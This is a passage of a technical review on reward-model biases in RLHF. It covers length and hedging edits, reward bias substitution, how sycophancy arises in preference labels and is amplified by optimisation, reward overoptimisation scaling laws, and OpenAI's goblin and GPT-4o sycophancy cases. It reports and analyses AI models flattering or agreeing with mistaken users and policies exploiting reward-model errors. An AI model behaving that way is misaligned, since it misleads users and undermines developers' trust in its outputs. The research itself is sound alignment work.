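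In *BIASREDUCER*, Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026) return to the last layer and edit only $w_r$. They train an encoder to measure named properties such as length, confidence and emoji use from the hidden state. For each property, they compute the covariance between the measurement and the hidden state, and remove part of $w_r$ along that direction. This is the projection described above with an adjustable strength. For a property that is either present or absent, the covariance points in the same direction as the difference of means. Given a new dataset, the method picks edits without preference labels, based on how strongly the scores vary with each property and how much each edit would change the scores.

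Combining several edits raised accuracy on RM-Bench's Hard part from 52.5% to 60.8%, averaged over five reward models. On a set of human votes chosen so that style conflicts with the preferred answer, accuracy rose from 32.8% to 50.8%. An average near 50% suggests that the edits removed much of the misleading preference for style, but not that the edited models could identify the better answer. Individual models ranged from 39.7% to 69.6%.

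When Liu, Miao and colleagues used the autoencoder's own direction for each property instead of the covariance, the average gains from a single edit fell from 6–16 points to about half a point. The autoencoder's direction is meant to isolate one feature, while the covariance also includes other features that tend to accompany the property in the data, so some of its larger gain may come from removing several related preferences at once. *HARVE* (2026), which edits the reward heads of eight models, similarly found that removing a whole group of directions worked better than removing the style-related or topic-specific ones separately.

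All of these edits leave the network's earlier computations in place or patch them during scoring. *Patterning in Practice* (2026) instead estimates how each training pair affects the unwanted behaviour, reweights the pairs, and retrains the reward model. This takes more compute, but it could change how the network computes its score.

### Does the bias move elsewhere?

Lamparth and colleagues, who include some of the projection method's developers, raise the main objection. They argue that correcting a reward model for one property can push the policy towards another, and they call this reward bias substitution. Tests on a fixed set of answers can miss it because training the policy changes which answers the reward model scores.

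A small example shows how it works. Suppose that answers vary in length and confidence according to a normal distribution, that each has variance 1, and that their correlation is $\rho$ in the starting policy. If the reward is $c_1$ times length plus $c_2$ times confidence, the optimal policy shifts the averages by

$$\Delta_{\text{length}} = \frac{c_1+\rho c_2}{\beta}, \qquad \Delta_{\text{confidence}} = \frac{c_2+\rho c_1}{\beta}.$$

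Let $\beta$ and both weights be 1, and let $\rho=-0.5$, so that longer answers tend to hedge more. Training then raises average length and average confidence by 0.5 each. If a developer removes length from the reward by setting $c_1=0$, average confidence rises by 1 instead. The weight on confidence is still 1, but the reward no longer favors longer answers, which tend to be less confident. If $\rho$ were 0, removing length would not change how much confidence rises.

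The outcome depends on the starting policy as well as the reward model. Lamparth and colleagues prove this more generally by constructing four starting policies. The reward model, the correction, the test answers and their true quality are the same in all four cases, so every test on those answers gives the same results. But training produces a clean improvement in one case, an improvement with a side effect in another, a substitution in the third, and a loss of quality in the fourth.

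Their main experiment trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct against Skywork-V2-Llama-8B with GRPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm. They subtracted 0, 4 or 8 points for every 100 tokens, with four runs at each setting. At the highest penalty, compared with no penalty:

- average length fell from 204 to 170 tokens;
- accuracy on TriviaQA, which asks open-ended factual questions, fell from 56% to 41%;
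- average stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84, and became a worse guide to whether the answer was right;
- accuracy on the multiple-choice test MMLU did not change.

Without the penalty, confidence and accuracy stayed at the level of the untrained policy, so the penalty caused the damage. It is less clear that it did so by shifting pressure onto confidence. A policy penalised for length may drop its hedges and some of the reasoning it needs to reach the right answer. That would raise confidence and lower accuracy even if the reward model gave no credit for confidence. The experiment also penalised length directly, which is cruder than removing a direction from the hidden state.

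The conditions for substitution appear to be common. Eight language models gave 14,375 answers to people describing personal conflicts, and the answers that endorsed the person's behaviour were about 125 characters shorter than the rest. Penalising length could therefore favour flattery, although one measure of flattery did not change significantly in the training runs. Lamparth and colleagues also surveyed 30 published corrections and found that none had enough evidence to rule out substitution. Twelve of the studies showed that the trained or selected answers improved, but did not check a stated list of other properties.

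The theorem shows what fixed tests can't detect, but not how often corrections fail. When Lamparth and colleagues re-examined the projection method with best-of-64 selection, it still improved results for four of the five reward models. Liu, Miao and colleagues trained two policies with GRPO. With the edited reward model, both policies gave shorter answers than with the original (285 words against 331 for one, 291 against 318 for the other) and were less sycophantic. A judge rated the first policy's answers higher in quality and the second's about the same. Shorter answers did not come with more flattery in these runs, but the researchers did not report confidence or factual accuracy, both of which got worse in the length-penalty experiment.

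Lamparth and colleagues recommend testing a correction with best-of-N selection or a short training run, from at least two starting policies, and tracking length, confidence and sycophancy together. This can rule out substitution only among the measured properties. A useful next experiment would repeat the length-penalty runs with the hedging direction also removed from the reward model. If confidence still rose and accuracy still fell, a reward for sounding confident would be an unlikely cause.

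### What a successful removal proves

If an edit works on new answers, the property's effect on the score must pass mostly through the removed direction. At the last layer, we learn little from this about how the network encodes the property, because the score is a single number read along $w_r$. Any property that reliably raises the score must move the hidden state along $w_r$, whatever computation came before.

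The test also doesn't show that the direction represents only the property used to find it. Fein and colleagues found their direction by comparing hedged and plain answers, and removing it cut one Skywork model's score gap from 20.2 to 5.2 points. A lack of hedging is unlikely to account for three-quarters of the chosen answers' advantage in RewardBench 2, so the direction probably also carries a good deal of information about general quality. None of the Skywork models' accuracies changed by more than 0.6 points under this edit, so the rest of the hidden state must contain much of the same information.

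A second test asks whether the property is still readable after the edit. Fein and colleagues trained a linear classifier to detect each property, removed the direction it used, and trained another. These are the ranges of AUC across the five reward models, where 0.5 is guessing:

| Property | First classifier | After removing one direction |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 0.84–1.00 | 0.51–0.77 |
| Hedging | 0.81–1.00 | 0.52–0.56 |
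| Answer order | 0.64–0.94 | 0.51–0.54 |
| Model-specific style | 0.66–0.85 | 0.53–0.62 |

Removing a single direction eliminates nearly all the information about hedging that a linear classifier can find. More information about length remains, especially in the smallest Skywork model. Style is harder to detect even before removal, but the share of detectable information eliminated is about the same as for length. These figures therefore don't support the idea that style is spread over many directions. Much of it may be encoded nonlinearly, or the style labels may be too noisy for any classifier to learn well.

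Edits in earlier layers can reveal more about the mechanism because later layers still process the result. Sun and colleagues removed a few formatting features near the input, and the scores changed in the expected direction, which is evidence that the later layers use those features. A last-layer edit cannot provide that evidence because it would work equally well whether the network detected formatting in layer 2 or layer 30.

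## Agreement with the user

Sycophancy means agreeing with or flattering the user when the facts don't justify it. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o because the update had made the model sycophantic. A common explanation for sycophancy is that people prefer answers that agree with them, and that reward models learn this preference from human labels.

Testing this is harder than testing for a length bias, because agreement is often right. Suppose a reward model adds $t$ to an answer's score for being correct and $a$ for agreeing with the user. The agreeing answer then leads the disagreeing one by

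$$a+t \;\text{ if the user is right}, \qquad a-t \;\text{ if the user is wrong}.$$

Suppose a reward model adds $a=1$ point for agreeing with the user and $t=3$ points for a correct answer. Agreeing then scores 4 points higher than disagreeing when the user is right and 2 points lower when the user is wrong. A test with only mistaken users would find no sycophancy, even though the model rewards agreement itself. On hard questions, where the model barely separates correct answers from incorrect ones, $t$ might fall to 0.5, and agreeing with a mistaken user would score half a point higher than disagreeing. Real reward models may not simply add the two terms, but a test needs both users who are right and users who are wrong, and results on easy questions may not predict results on hard ones.

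### Agreement in the labels

In 2023, Sharma and colleagues estimated both weights in human choices by regressing the labels of 15,000 HH-RLHF pairs on the 23 features mentioned earlier. The regression correctly predicted the preferred answer in 71.3% of held-out pairs, compared with about 72% for a 52-billion-parameter reward model. No single feature changed an answer's chance of being preferred by more than about 6 percentage points. Matching the user's beliefs, biases and preferences was consistently among the most predictive features, though it did not always rank first. Truthfulness also made an answer more likely to be preferred, so $a$ and $t$ were both positive in these labels.

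The estimate of $a$ may be too high. Users are often right, so an answer that matches a user's belief is more likely to be true. Where GPT-4 misjudged whether an answer was true, the regression could attribute to agreement some of the effect of truth.

*From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) separated the two by having a language model grade whether each user's claim was valid. The model also placed each answer on a seven-step scale from strong challenge to explicit endorsement. Its judgments of inappropriate agreement matched human judgments in about 92% of 398 test cases. The table compares the chosen and rejected answers in pairs where the user had made a claim. Chatbot Arena is the former name of LMArena.

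| Dataset | Chosen answer agrees more (%) | Equally (%) | Less (%) | More minus less |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 35.5 | 39.6 | 24.9 | +10.6 |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4 | 51.8 | 19.8 | +8.6 |
| Community Alignment | 15.8 | 69.8 | 14.3 | +1.5 |

When one answer agreed with the user more than the other did, people chose it about 59% of the time in the first two datasets and 52% in the third. Agreement therefore predicts the labels about as well as length did in the datasets described earlier.

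Much of this agreement was with users who were right. In HH-RLHF, the difference in the last column was +14.5 points for valid factual claims and +3.4 for invalid moral or interpersonal ones. In Community Alignment, it was +4.1 and −2.3. In Chatbot Arena, the difference was larger for the invalid moral claims, at +23.4, than for the valid factual ones, at +14.2. The two kinds of claim differ in subject matter as well as validity, and people may welcome endorsement more on moral questions than on factual ones. The voters also differ between datasets. Chatbot Arena's voters are real users judging answers to their own messages, so they may be voting for answers that endorse their own bad conduct.

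The preference for agreement was stronger when the user seemed closed to disagreement. Higher stakes had no consistent effect. When stakes were high rather than low, the difference rose from 7.8 to 16.3 points in Chatbot Arena but fell from 12.5 to 2.9 points in HH-RLHF.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that the labels only weakly support the idea that annotators generally reward flattery. But a reward model could still learn to reward flattery from labels like these. If most users in the data are right, the labels mainly determine the sum $a+t$, which leaves the same ambiguity as with length and information. Bhattacharjee and colleagues did not train reward models on the labels to test this. Their comparison also does not control for other properties of the answers, so the more agreeable answers may have been better in other ways.

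### Mistaken and correct users

Fein and colleagues tested the five reward models described in the previous section with both kinds of user. They added a guess to each question, in the form "I think the answer is...", and recorded how often the reward model favoured the suggested answer. They kept only the questions that the model answered correctly without a guess, so a model that ignored the guesses would agree with mistaken users 0% of the time and with correct users 100%.

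The last column below, which is not in the paper, is the rate at which the model agreed with mistaken users minus the rate at which it failed to pick the correct answer even when the user had suggested it.

| Reward model | Agrees with a mistaken user (%) | Agrees with a correct user (%) | Effect of the wrong guess (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 63.3 | 60.2 | 23.5 |
| Skywork-V2-Qwen-0.6B | 43.1 | 84.0 | 27.1 |
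| Skywork-V2-Qwen-8B | 23.7 | 95.9 | 19.6 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 58.3 | 99.6 | 57.9 |
| Skywork-V2-Llama-8B | 30.8 | 89.3 | 20.1 |

Fein and colleagues found significant sycophancy in all five models and less of it in the four newer ones. The second finding is doubtful. DeBERTa had picked the correct answer to all these questions, yet when the user suggested the correct answer, it switched to another 40% of the time, which agreement can't explain. Adding any sentence to the prompt seems to disturb DeBERTa's rankings, and this probably inflates its 63.3% as well. With this effect subtracted, DeBERTa looks much like the Skywork models, and AllenAI's newer model is by far the most sycophantic.

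Some deference to a mistaken user may also be reasonable. When a model ranks the correct answer first by only a tiny margin, a user's guess is useful evidence. The test treats these questions the same as those with a large margin.

Sharma and colleagues had earlier studied the effect of question difficulty, using the reward model Anthropic trained for Claude 2. They collected 266 misconceptions and wrote prompts in which a user states one and asks for a comment. The sycophantic answers were persuasive because a related reward model had selected each one from 4,096 samples. The Claude 2 reward model scored them above a bare correction for 95% of the misconceptions. When the correction also explained why the user was wrong, it usually scored higher than the sycophantic answer. On the hardest misconceptions, though, the sycophantic answer still scored higher 45% of the time.

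The 95% figure is weak evidence of sycophancy because it comes from comparing a short, unexplained correction with a carefully selected argument. The trend with difficulty is more informative. Difficulty is measured by the probability Claude 2 assigned to the misconception being true, so on the hardest ones a model has little basis for rewarding the correction. A constant reward for agreement and a reward for truth that shrinks as difficulty rises would produce this trend, but so would a reward for persuasive writing with no reward for agreement.

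Crowdworkers similarly chose the explained correction less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. Five of them judged each pair, without internet access. They hadn't stated the misconceptions themselves, so a wish to have their own views confirmed probably doesn't explain this. Presumably they often couldn't tell which answer was true. Collecting more labels from people in the same position would reproduce the problem.

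Sharma and colleagues also used the Claude 2 reward model to select the best of up to 32 sampled answers. This selection made answers less likely to adopt a user's stated belief or repeat a user's mistake. With the same model, the selected answers were even less sycophantic when the conversation being scored began with a request for truthful replies. The model therefore contained information that distinguished sycophantic answers from other answers, but this information affected its scores less without the request.

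When a reward model chose from 4,096 samples written to be sycophantic, about 75% of its picks for the hardest misconceptions were still sycophantic. With a perfect judge, about 25% would have been.

Reinforcement learning gave less encouraging results than selection. As Anthropic trained Claude 2 this way, the model repeated users' mistakes more often, and its feedback on a text depended more on whether the user liked the text. The model was already somewhat sycophantic before this stage, so pretraining and supervised fine-tuning must also have contributed.

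### Features and directions for agreement

Riggs and Brinkmann tested the agreement features in their reward model by asking simple questions, such as who wrote *Huckleberry Finn*, and adding statements in which the assistant said it was wrong and the user was right. These statements raised the score considerably. One feature was active on "I stand corrected" and two on "You're right". Ablating all three lowered the score, but part of the gain remained, as it had in their tests with repetition and web addresses.

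These features appear to detect phrases such as "You're right". An assistant that has made a real mistake should also say this, and the same features would presumably be active then. To find out whether the reward model favours giving in to users or just politely admitting mistakes, one would have to score the phrases in replies to users who are right and to users who are wrong.

Fein and colleagues instead applied their projection method, using a direction that separates answers that repeat the user's suggestion from answers that don't. Averaging their results over the five models and four sets of questions gives the following:

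| Type of agreement | Before (%) | After (%) |
|---|---|---|
| With a mistaken user, where the model had been right | 44.0 | 38.4 |
| With a correct user, where the model had been wrong | 51.1 | 27.0 |

The second row covers questions that the previous table excludes. The edit removed far more helpful agreement than harmful agreement, and left helpful agreement near the 25% expected from guessing among four options. The worst case was the AllenAI model on mathematics questions, where agreement with mistaken users rose from 75.6% to 88.7% and helpful agreement fell from 96.3% to 27.6%.

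If the direction had contained only a fixed bonus for agreement, removing it should have reduced both kinds of agreement. The direction may also have carried information about which answer was correct, so that removing it lowered $t$ along with $a$. Fein and colleagues similarly conclude that agreement overlaps with useful signals in the activations.

They also trained a linear classifier to distinguish agreement with mistaken users from agreement with correct ones. Its AUC ranged from 0.49 to 0.77 across the reward models, compared with 0.81 to 1.00 for detecting hedging. This suggests that a linear edit is unlikely to remove only agreement with mistaken users.

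The classifier may understate what the hidden states contain. Skywork-V2-Qwen-8B scored the agreeing answer higher for 96% of the correct users and 24% of the mistaken ones, and its score is a linear function of those hidden states. But the reward head has an easier task, since it only ranks two answers to the same prompt, while the classifier has to compare answers to different questions. A fairer test would train the classifier on the difference between the agreeing and disagreeing answers to each prompt.

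### A contradiction between two small tests

Nadaf's library gives two results about the same Skywork reward model that seem to conflict. Of the six concept directions, agreement aligns most closely with the reward head, with a cosine of 0.340. Yet flattering agreement with a false claim scores much lower than an honest correction, with an effect size of $d=-5.82$.

Nadaf suggests that the model rewards substantive agreement and penalises flattery. In the notation above, $a+t$ is positive and $a-t$ is negative. Both hold whenever $t > |a|$, so the two results are compatible, whether the reward model rewards or penalises agreement itself.

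The effect size also comes from only two pairs. Cohen's $d$ is the average change in score divided by the standard deviation of the changes, so with two pairs it is large whenever the two changes are similar. Penalties of 9.0 and 11.5 points give a $d$ of about −5.8, and so do penalties of 0.090 and 0.115. Cohen's $d$ therefore doesn't measure how severe the penalty is, and ArmoRM's −11.92 doesn't necessarily mean a harsher one. A $t$-test on two pairs with $d=-5.82$ gives a $p$-value of about 0.08 at best. Nadaf cautions that samples this small are unstable and recommends at least 30 pairs for reliable claims.

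The cosine is weak evidence too, because at the last layer its sign only shows which of the library's texts scored higher on average. The contradiction is therefore between average scores on two small sets of texts, not between the network's internals and its behaviour. Agreement's cosine is also only 0.05 above the average for the six concepts, so most of it may reflect the difference in general quality that all six seem to share.

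In the larger test by Fein and colleagues, a later Skywork model, also built on Llama, agreed with 89% of correct users and 31% of mistaken ones. This broadly fits Nadaf's interpretation, but with many exceptions. Scoring an agreeing and a disagreeing answer for each of, say, 100 correct users and 100 mistaken ones could settle the question for the original model, if both groups had the same questions and wording. Half the sum of the two groups' average score gaps would estimate $a$, and half their difference would estimate $t$.

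### Training against a planted phrase

Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF*, try to prevent such biases during training. Their model, CausalRM, encodes the hidden state as two smaller vectors. The causal vector feeds the reward head, and the other is meant to hold everything irrelevant to preference, such as length or sycophantic style. A second head learns to predict preferences from this other vector, and training adjusts the encoder to make those predictions fail. A decoder must also rebuild the hidden state from both vectors, which discourages the encoder from discarding information.

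To test for sycophancy, Yang and colleagues added "Sure, here is the response:" to the start of 80% of the chosen answers and 20% of the rejected ones in HH-RLHF. When only one answer in a pair had the prefix, that answer was the chosen one 94% of the time. In the test data, the prefix was equally common on chosen and rejected answers, so it did not help predict the choice.

| Reward model | Accuracy after training on clean data (%) | After training with the prefix (%) |
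|---|---|---|
| Standard | 70.6 | 59.2 |
| InfoRM | 70.8 | 66.8 |
| CausalRM | 72.3 | 70.6 |

(The accuracies after clean training are for the unmodified test data.) The standard model probably not only followed the prefix but also learned less about the answers themselves, since the prefix had made so many training pairs easy. If the test prefixes were independent, exactly one answer had the prefix in 42% of the pairs. If the model had guessed on those pairs and done as well as before on the rest, its accuracy would have been about 62%, but it fell to 59.2%.

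It is less clear why CausalRM resists the prefix. The prefix predicts the training labels, so the training objective favors keeping it in the causal vector and removing it from the other one. InfoRM, an earlier method that only limits how much information reaches the reward head, achieves much of the same improvement. The limit on information may therefore matter more than the division into two vectors.

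The experiment also relates only loosely to sycophancy, because the prefix is a stock phrase that doesn't endorse any claim or depend on whether the user is right. Real agreement is harder to separate from response quality, since agreeing with the user is often correct and deserves a high reward. The result is good evidence that CausalRM resists a planted phrase, but Yang and colleagues did not test whether it gives less reward to responses that agree with mistaken users.

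### Giving sycophancy its own weight

If a reward has a separate term for sycophancy, developers can see and change that term's weight. In *From Constitutions to Control*, Gaebler, Isley and colleagues (2026) built such a reward from Anthropic's constitution for Claude, a public statement of how the model should behave. Three language models each scored candidate answers on a list of behaviours and used the constitution to rank them. A regression then found the weights on those scores that best reproduced each model's rankings.

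The grader measured sycophancy by comparing an answer with new answers to the same prompt with the user's opinion removed. If the substance changed, the answer counted as sycophantic. The grader did not have to decide whether the user was right, because the facts are the same with and without the opinion.

The three models applied the same constitution, which discourages sycophancy, but the weight on sycophancy fitted to their rankings was positive for Gemma 3 12B, near zero for Qwen3 14B and negative for GPT-OSS 20B. Human labellers cannot have caused Gemma's result, because the judgments came from AI models. The positive weight could partly reflect something else that tends to accompany sycophancy and that the other listed behaviours did not fully capture.

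Gaebler and colleagues then penalised sycophancy, selected the highest-scoring candidate for each prompt, and fine-tuned the three models on the selected answers. In the test, a user says they like or dislike a text, and the model rates it out of five. A larger penalty substantially narrowed the gap between ratings of liked and disliked texts for all three models. Training used poems and mathematical solutions, but the gap also narrowed for arguments.

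Some of the gap remained, partly because the grader sometimes gave the more sycophantic answer the lower sycophancy score. Selecting from a fixed set of candidates limits how far a policy can exploit such errors. Reinforcement learning against the same reward might exploit them more, but Gaebler and colleagues did not test this.

Explicit criteria can also introduce a reward for agreement. Bhattacharjee and colleagues had a language model write grading instructions for 20 desirable values, including supportiveness and social harmony. The request did not mention sycophancy, but the instructions for supportiveness rewarded answers that validated the user's views. The researchers trained Llama 3.2 3B with each set of instructions, and with a set favouring the opposite of each value. Inappropriate agreement averaged 39.9% with the instructions favouring the values, 36.9% with the opposite instructions,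 and 37.9% with a neutral judge. It was higher with the instructions favouring the value than with their opposite for all 20 values.

This shows that the mechanism is possible, but not that it is common. The researchers had searched for values likely to produce it, and 20 randomly chosen values had effects in both directions.

A policy's sycophancy is also an unreliable measure of how much its reward model favours agreement, because the prompt can change sycophancy without any further training. In a separate experiment with 14 language models, Bhattacharjee and colleagues placed a one-paragraph description of the user before the question, and inappropriate agreement rose by an average of 7.0 percentage points.

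## How training on the reward enlarges its errors

A policy's sycophancy also depends on how strongly developers optimise it against the reward model. The ideal policy reweights answers by $\exp(r/\beta)$, so a reward model that favours agreement only slightly can produce a policy that agrees most of the time. The same is true of length, confidence or any other property the reward model favours.

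### A small edge in the reward

Suppose a starting policy gives a certain type of answer 10% of the time. This type is no better than the alternatives, but the reward model scores it 0.3 higher. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, that difference predicts that people choose it 57% of the time instead of 50%. Training with $\beta=0.1$ multiplies the odds of this type by $e^{0.3/0.1}=e^3\approx 20$. The odds rise from 1:9 to about 20:9, so the trained policy gives this type of answer 69% of the time.

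| $\beta$ | Odds multiplied by | New share of answers (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.3 | 13 |
| 0.3 | 2.7 | 23 |
| 0.1 | 20 | 69 |
| 0.05 | 403 | 98 |

These figures assume that training reaches its optimum, which may be very far from the starting policy. If scores within each type have a standard deviation of 1, the optimum at $\beta=0.1$ has a KL divergence of about 50 from the starting policy. Picking the best of 60,000 samples gives a divergence of only about 10. A training run that stopped at 10 would raise the share to about 30%, because most of the change in the policy would be toward better-scoring answers of both types.

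Picking the best of $N$ samples depends only on the order of the scores. If the favoured type makes up 10% of samples and all answers of a type score the same, a favoured answer is picked whenever at least one appears. The probability of this is $1-0.9^N$, which is 34% for $N=4$ and 81% for $N=16$, and it is the same for an edge of 0.003 as for an edge of 0.3. If scores within each type vary with a standard deviation of 1, an edge of 0.3 changes which answer is picked only when the top scores are close. The probability of picking a favoured answer is then about 15% for $N=16$ and 22% for $N=1{,}000$.

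### When optimisation increases a behaviour

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, give the general condition. (Their $\beta$ is the inverse of the one used here, so the formulas below replace it with $1/\beta$.) Let $g$ be 1 if an answer shows the behaviour and 0 if it doesn't. For any prompt,

$$P_{\pi^*}(g=1)-P_{\pi_0}(g=1)=\frac{\mathrm{Cov}_{\pi_0}\big(g,\,e^{r/\beta}\big)}{Z},$$

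where $Z$ is the average of $e^{r/\beta}$ over the starting policy's answers. The behaviour increases exactly when it is positively correlated with $e^{r/\beta}$ among those answers. If $m_1$ is the average of $e^{r/\beta}$ over answers with the behaviour and $m_0$ the average over the rest, the formula is equivalent to

$$\text{new odds}=\text{old odds}\times\frac{m_1}{m_0}.$$

In the first example, $m_1/m_0$ was 20. If the starting policy never shows the behaviour, the behaviour's odds are zero and stay zero, however high its reward.

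When $\beta$ is large, $e^{r/\beta}$ is close to $1+r/\beta$, and only the average scores of the two groups matter. As $\beta$ shrinks, the highest scores come to dominate $m_1$ and $m_0$, and the direction of the change can reverse. Shapira and colleagues construct such a case, and here is a similar one with the groups swapped. A user is mistaken, and the starting policy agrees half the time. Every correction scores 1. Of the agreeing answers, 99% score 0 and 1% score 3, perhaps because they are unusually persuasive. Agreeing answers average only 0.03, but the policy's rate of agreement changes as follows:

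| $\beta$ | Agrees with the user (%) |
|---|---|
| Before training | 50 |
| 2 | 39 |
| 1 | 30 |
| 0.5 | 40 |
| 0.2 | 99.5 |

For best-of-$N$ selection, the weight $e^{r/\beta}/Z$ becomes $N U^{N-1}$, where $U$ is the share of the starting policy's answers that score no higher than the given answer. In the example, picking the best of 16 cuts agreement to 8%, while picking the best of 1,000 raises it to 99%. A developer who tested the reward model only with best-of-16 selection would think it discouraged sycophancy.

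### From the labels to the reward gap

Shapira and colleagues also derive the reward gap from the labels. Call a pair mixed if one answer agrees with the mistaken user and the other corrects them. If $P$ is the probability that labellers prefer the agreeing answer in a given mixed pair, define

$$B=\mathbb{E}\left[\log\frac{P}{1-P}\right],$$

averaged over mixed pairs. Under the assumptions below, $B$ equals the difference between the average scores of agreeing and correcting answers. If labellers preferred the agreeing answer 57.4% of the time in every mixed pair, $B$ would be 0.3, the same edge as in the first example. A preference of this size is plausible. In HH-RLHF, people chose the more agreeable answer about 59% of the time, although many of those users were right.

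Labellers can prefer agreement in most mixed pairs even when $B$ is negative. Suppose that they prefer 90% of the agreeing answers to a correction 60% of the time, but prefer the other 10%, which are crude flattery, only 1% of the time. They then prefer agreement in 54% of mixed pairs, but $B=0.9\times0.41-0.1\times4.60=-0.09$. Training reduces agreement, as the averages predict, only if $\beta$ is above about 10, which means almost no optimisation. At $\beta=0.1$, the policy drops the crude flattery but keeps the other agreeing answers, and the odds of agreement rise by a factor of 52.

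The covariance formula assumes that training reaches the exact optimum separately for every prompt, though the version for best-of-$N$ selection does not. The result for $B$ also assumes unlimited labels, a reward model that can represent any scoring function, and preferences that follow the Bradley-Terry model. In one of the paper's counterexamples, people's preferences are circular, and the best-fitting reward model scores agreeing answers 0.07 lower on average even though $B$ is 0.32. Small departures from the assumptions do less harm. If all the probabilities in mixed pairs lie between 10% and 90%, and the reward model's predictions are off by 2 percentage points on average, the gap is at least $B-0.22$.

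Shapira and colleagues then measured the gap in three public reward models, using factual questions where the user suggests a wrong answer or doubts a right one. For each prompt, they told a language model to write 64 answers supporting the user and 64 correcting the user. The supportive answers scored higher on average for 30–40% of prompts. Some of the gap may come from style, because the two sets of instructions probably produced different tones and the researchers did not control for length or sentiment.

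When they picked the best of $N$ answers from another language model, agreement rose with $N$ on the prompts where supportive answers had scored higher, and fell on the others. The same reward model measured this gap in scores and picked the answers, so the result mainly shows that the gap carries over from one model's answers to another's. Supportive answers had scored lower on most prompts, so optimisation could still reduce sycophancy overall, as selection with the Claude 2 reward model did in Sharma and colleagues' study.

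The theory also gives the smallest correction that would stop agreement from rising above its starting level, a penalty of $\beta\log(m_1/m_0)$ on agreement with false claims. In the first example, the penalty is exactly 0.3. Shapira and colleagues did not test it. It needs a reliable detector of such agreement, and a policy could learn to exploit the detector's mistakes. Penalizing one property can also push a policy towards another, as the experiments with length penalties suggested.

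### Growth without an error in the reward

A behaviour can spread even if the reward never favours a wrong answer. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (Soubki, Tan and Cranmer, 2026) applies a similar covariance formula, known in biology as the Price equation, to single training steps. The equation describes how natural selection changes the average value of a trait.

In one experiment, a language model with half a billion parameters was trained on arithmetic questions with four options and a hint from the user, and was rewarded only for correct answers. When at least half of the training hints were right, the model followed almost every wrong hint in the test by the end of training. When 25% or fewer were right, or there were no hints, wrong hints had almost no effect by then. A random hint would be right 25% of the time, so the model learned to follow hints only when the training hints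 were right more often than chance.

A sycophantic policy doesn't prove that its reward model favours agreement with mistaken users. The reward model may simply have scored correct answers highly on prompts where most users were right.

Soubki and colleagues also tracked 15 sparse autoencoder features in another small model. Features that were more active on high-reward answers at the start generally became more active during training, mostly within the first five steps. The Price equation matched these changes closely, but it cannot forecast them, because it holds by definition and requires knowing how each answer's probability changed.

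### Overoptimisation

When developers optimise a policy too hard against a reward model, the scores keep rising but the answers stop improving and eventually get worse. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured this in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. To avoid paying for human labels at every stage, they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters to label 100,000 pairs of answers. They trained smaller reward models on these labels, optimised policies against these models, and scored the policies' answers with the gold model.

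The gold score first rose and then fell. It followed $d(a-bd)$ for best-of-$N$ selection and $d(a-b\log d)$ for reinforcement learning, where $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy and $a$ and $b$ are fitted constants. Larger reward models and more data gave better gold scores. A KL penalty had the same effect on the gold score as stopping early, although Gao and colleagues warn that this may depend on their training settings.

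Simple noise can't explain why the gold score falls. Suppose that a reward model's score is the gold score plus independent noise, and that both are normally distributed with mean zero. Among answers that the reward model scores at $s$, the average gold score is then

$$s\cdot\frac{\mathrm{Var}(\text{gold})}{\mathrm{Var}(\text{gold})+\mathrm{Var}(\text{noise})}.$$

This is lower than $s$ but still rises with it, so more optimisation would always help. The gold score can fall only if the errors have some other structure, such as being worst among the highest-scoring answers.

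*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the formula for overoptimization in reinforcement learning also fits methods that train a policy on preference pairs without a separate reward model. Correcting for length did not remove the overoptimization. According to the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), the pattern is consistent across training methods and model sizes.

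*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) proves that, in a simplified setting, the achievable gain in true reward grows roughly as $\sqrt{\min(\log M, K)}$, where $M$ is the number of preference comparisons and $K$ is the KL divergence allowed. Raising $K$ beyond about $\log M$ therefore brings no further gain and risks exploiting errors in the learned reward.

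To test this, they used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and trained reward models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on $M$ comparisons, with $M$ ranging from 600 to 300,000. The best gold score reached when a reward model picked among up to 8,192 answers rose almost linearly with $\sqrt{\log M}$. For the smallest reward model, $\log M$ fitted about as well, so the exact form is uncertain, but the returns clearly diminish. If the gain in gold score were proportional to $\sqrt{\log M}$, going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons would increase the gain by only about 40%.

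The proof assumes that each answer's true reward is independent of the others, so a comparison gives no information about answers outside it. A real reward model generalises, which helps it score new answers but can also spread one bias across all of them. Aouad and colleagues selected or reweighted existing samples instead of training a policy, and their gold model may not match human preferences.

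### Two cases from ChatGPT

In *Where the goblins came from* (2026), OpenAI describes how a reward for one personality gave its models a habit of mentioning goblins and gremlins. ChatGPT's use of "goblin" rose by 175% after the launch of GPT-5.1. The habit was concentrated in Nerdy, an optional playful personality that accounted for 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of goblin mentions. Goblin mentions were therefore nearly 80 times as frequent per response there as elsewhere.

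To find the cause, OpenAI used its coding agent, Codex, to compare answers written during reinforcement learning that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with answers to the same tasks that didn't. The reward meant to encourage the Nerdy style scored the answers with these words higher in 76.2% of the datasets audited. Some of those answers may have scored higher because they were more playful overall. Replacing the creature words and scoring the answers again would test this. OpenAI doesn't report the average size of the advantage, but the first example shows that it need not have been large.

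During training, mentions of the creatures increased by nearly the same proportion without the Nerdy prompt as with it. OpenAI applied the reward only to Nerdy prompts, but a real policy uses the same weights for all prompts, so training on some can also change its answers to others. The formula for the ideal policy can't explain this spread because it treats every prompt separately. Developers also reuse models' answers as training data, and OpenAI found many examples with creature words in the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5. GPT-5.5 never had the Nerdy personality, but it used the words more than GPT-5.4 did. OpenAI has since removed the reward and filtered creature words from its training data.

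The explanation for the sycophantic GPT-4o update is more tentative. OpenAI says in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, changes to memory, and newer data. It believes that these changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. User feedback sometimes favours agreeable answers, so it probably added to the shift.

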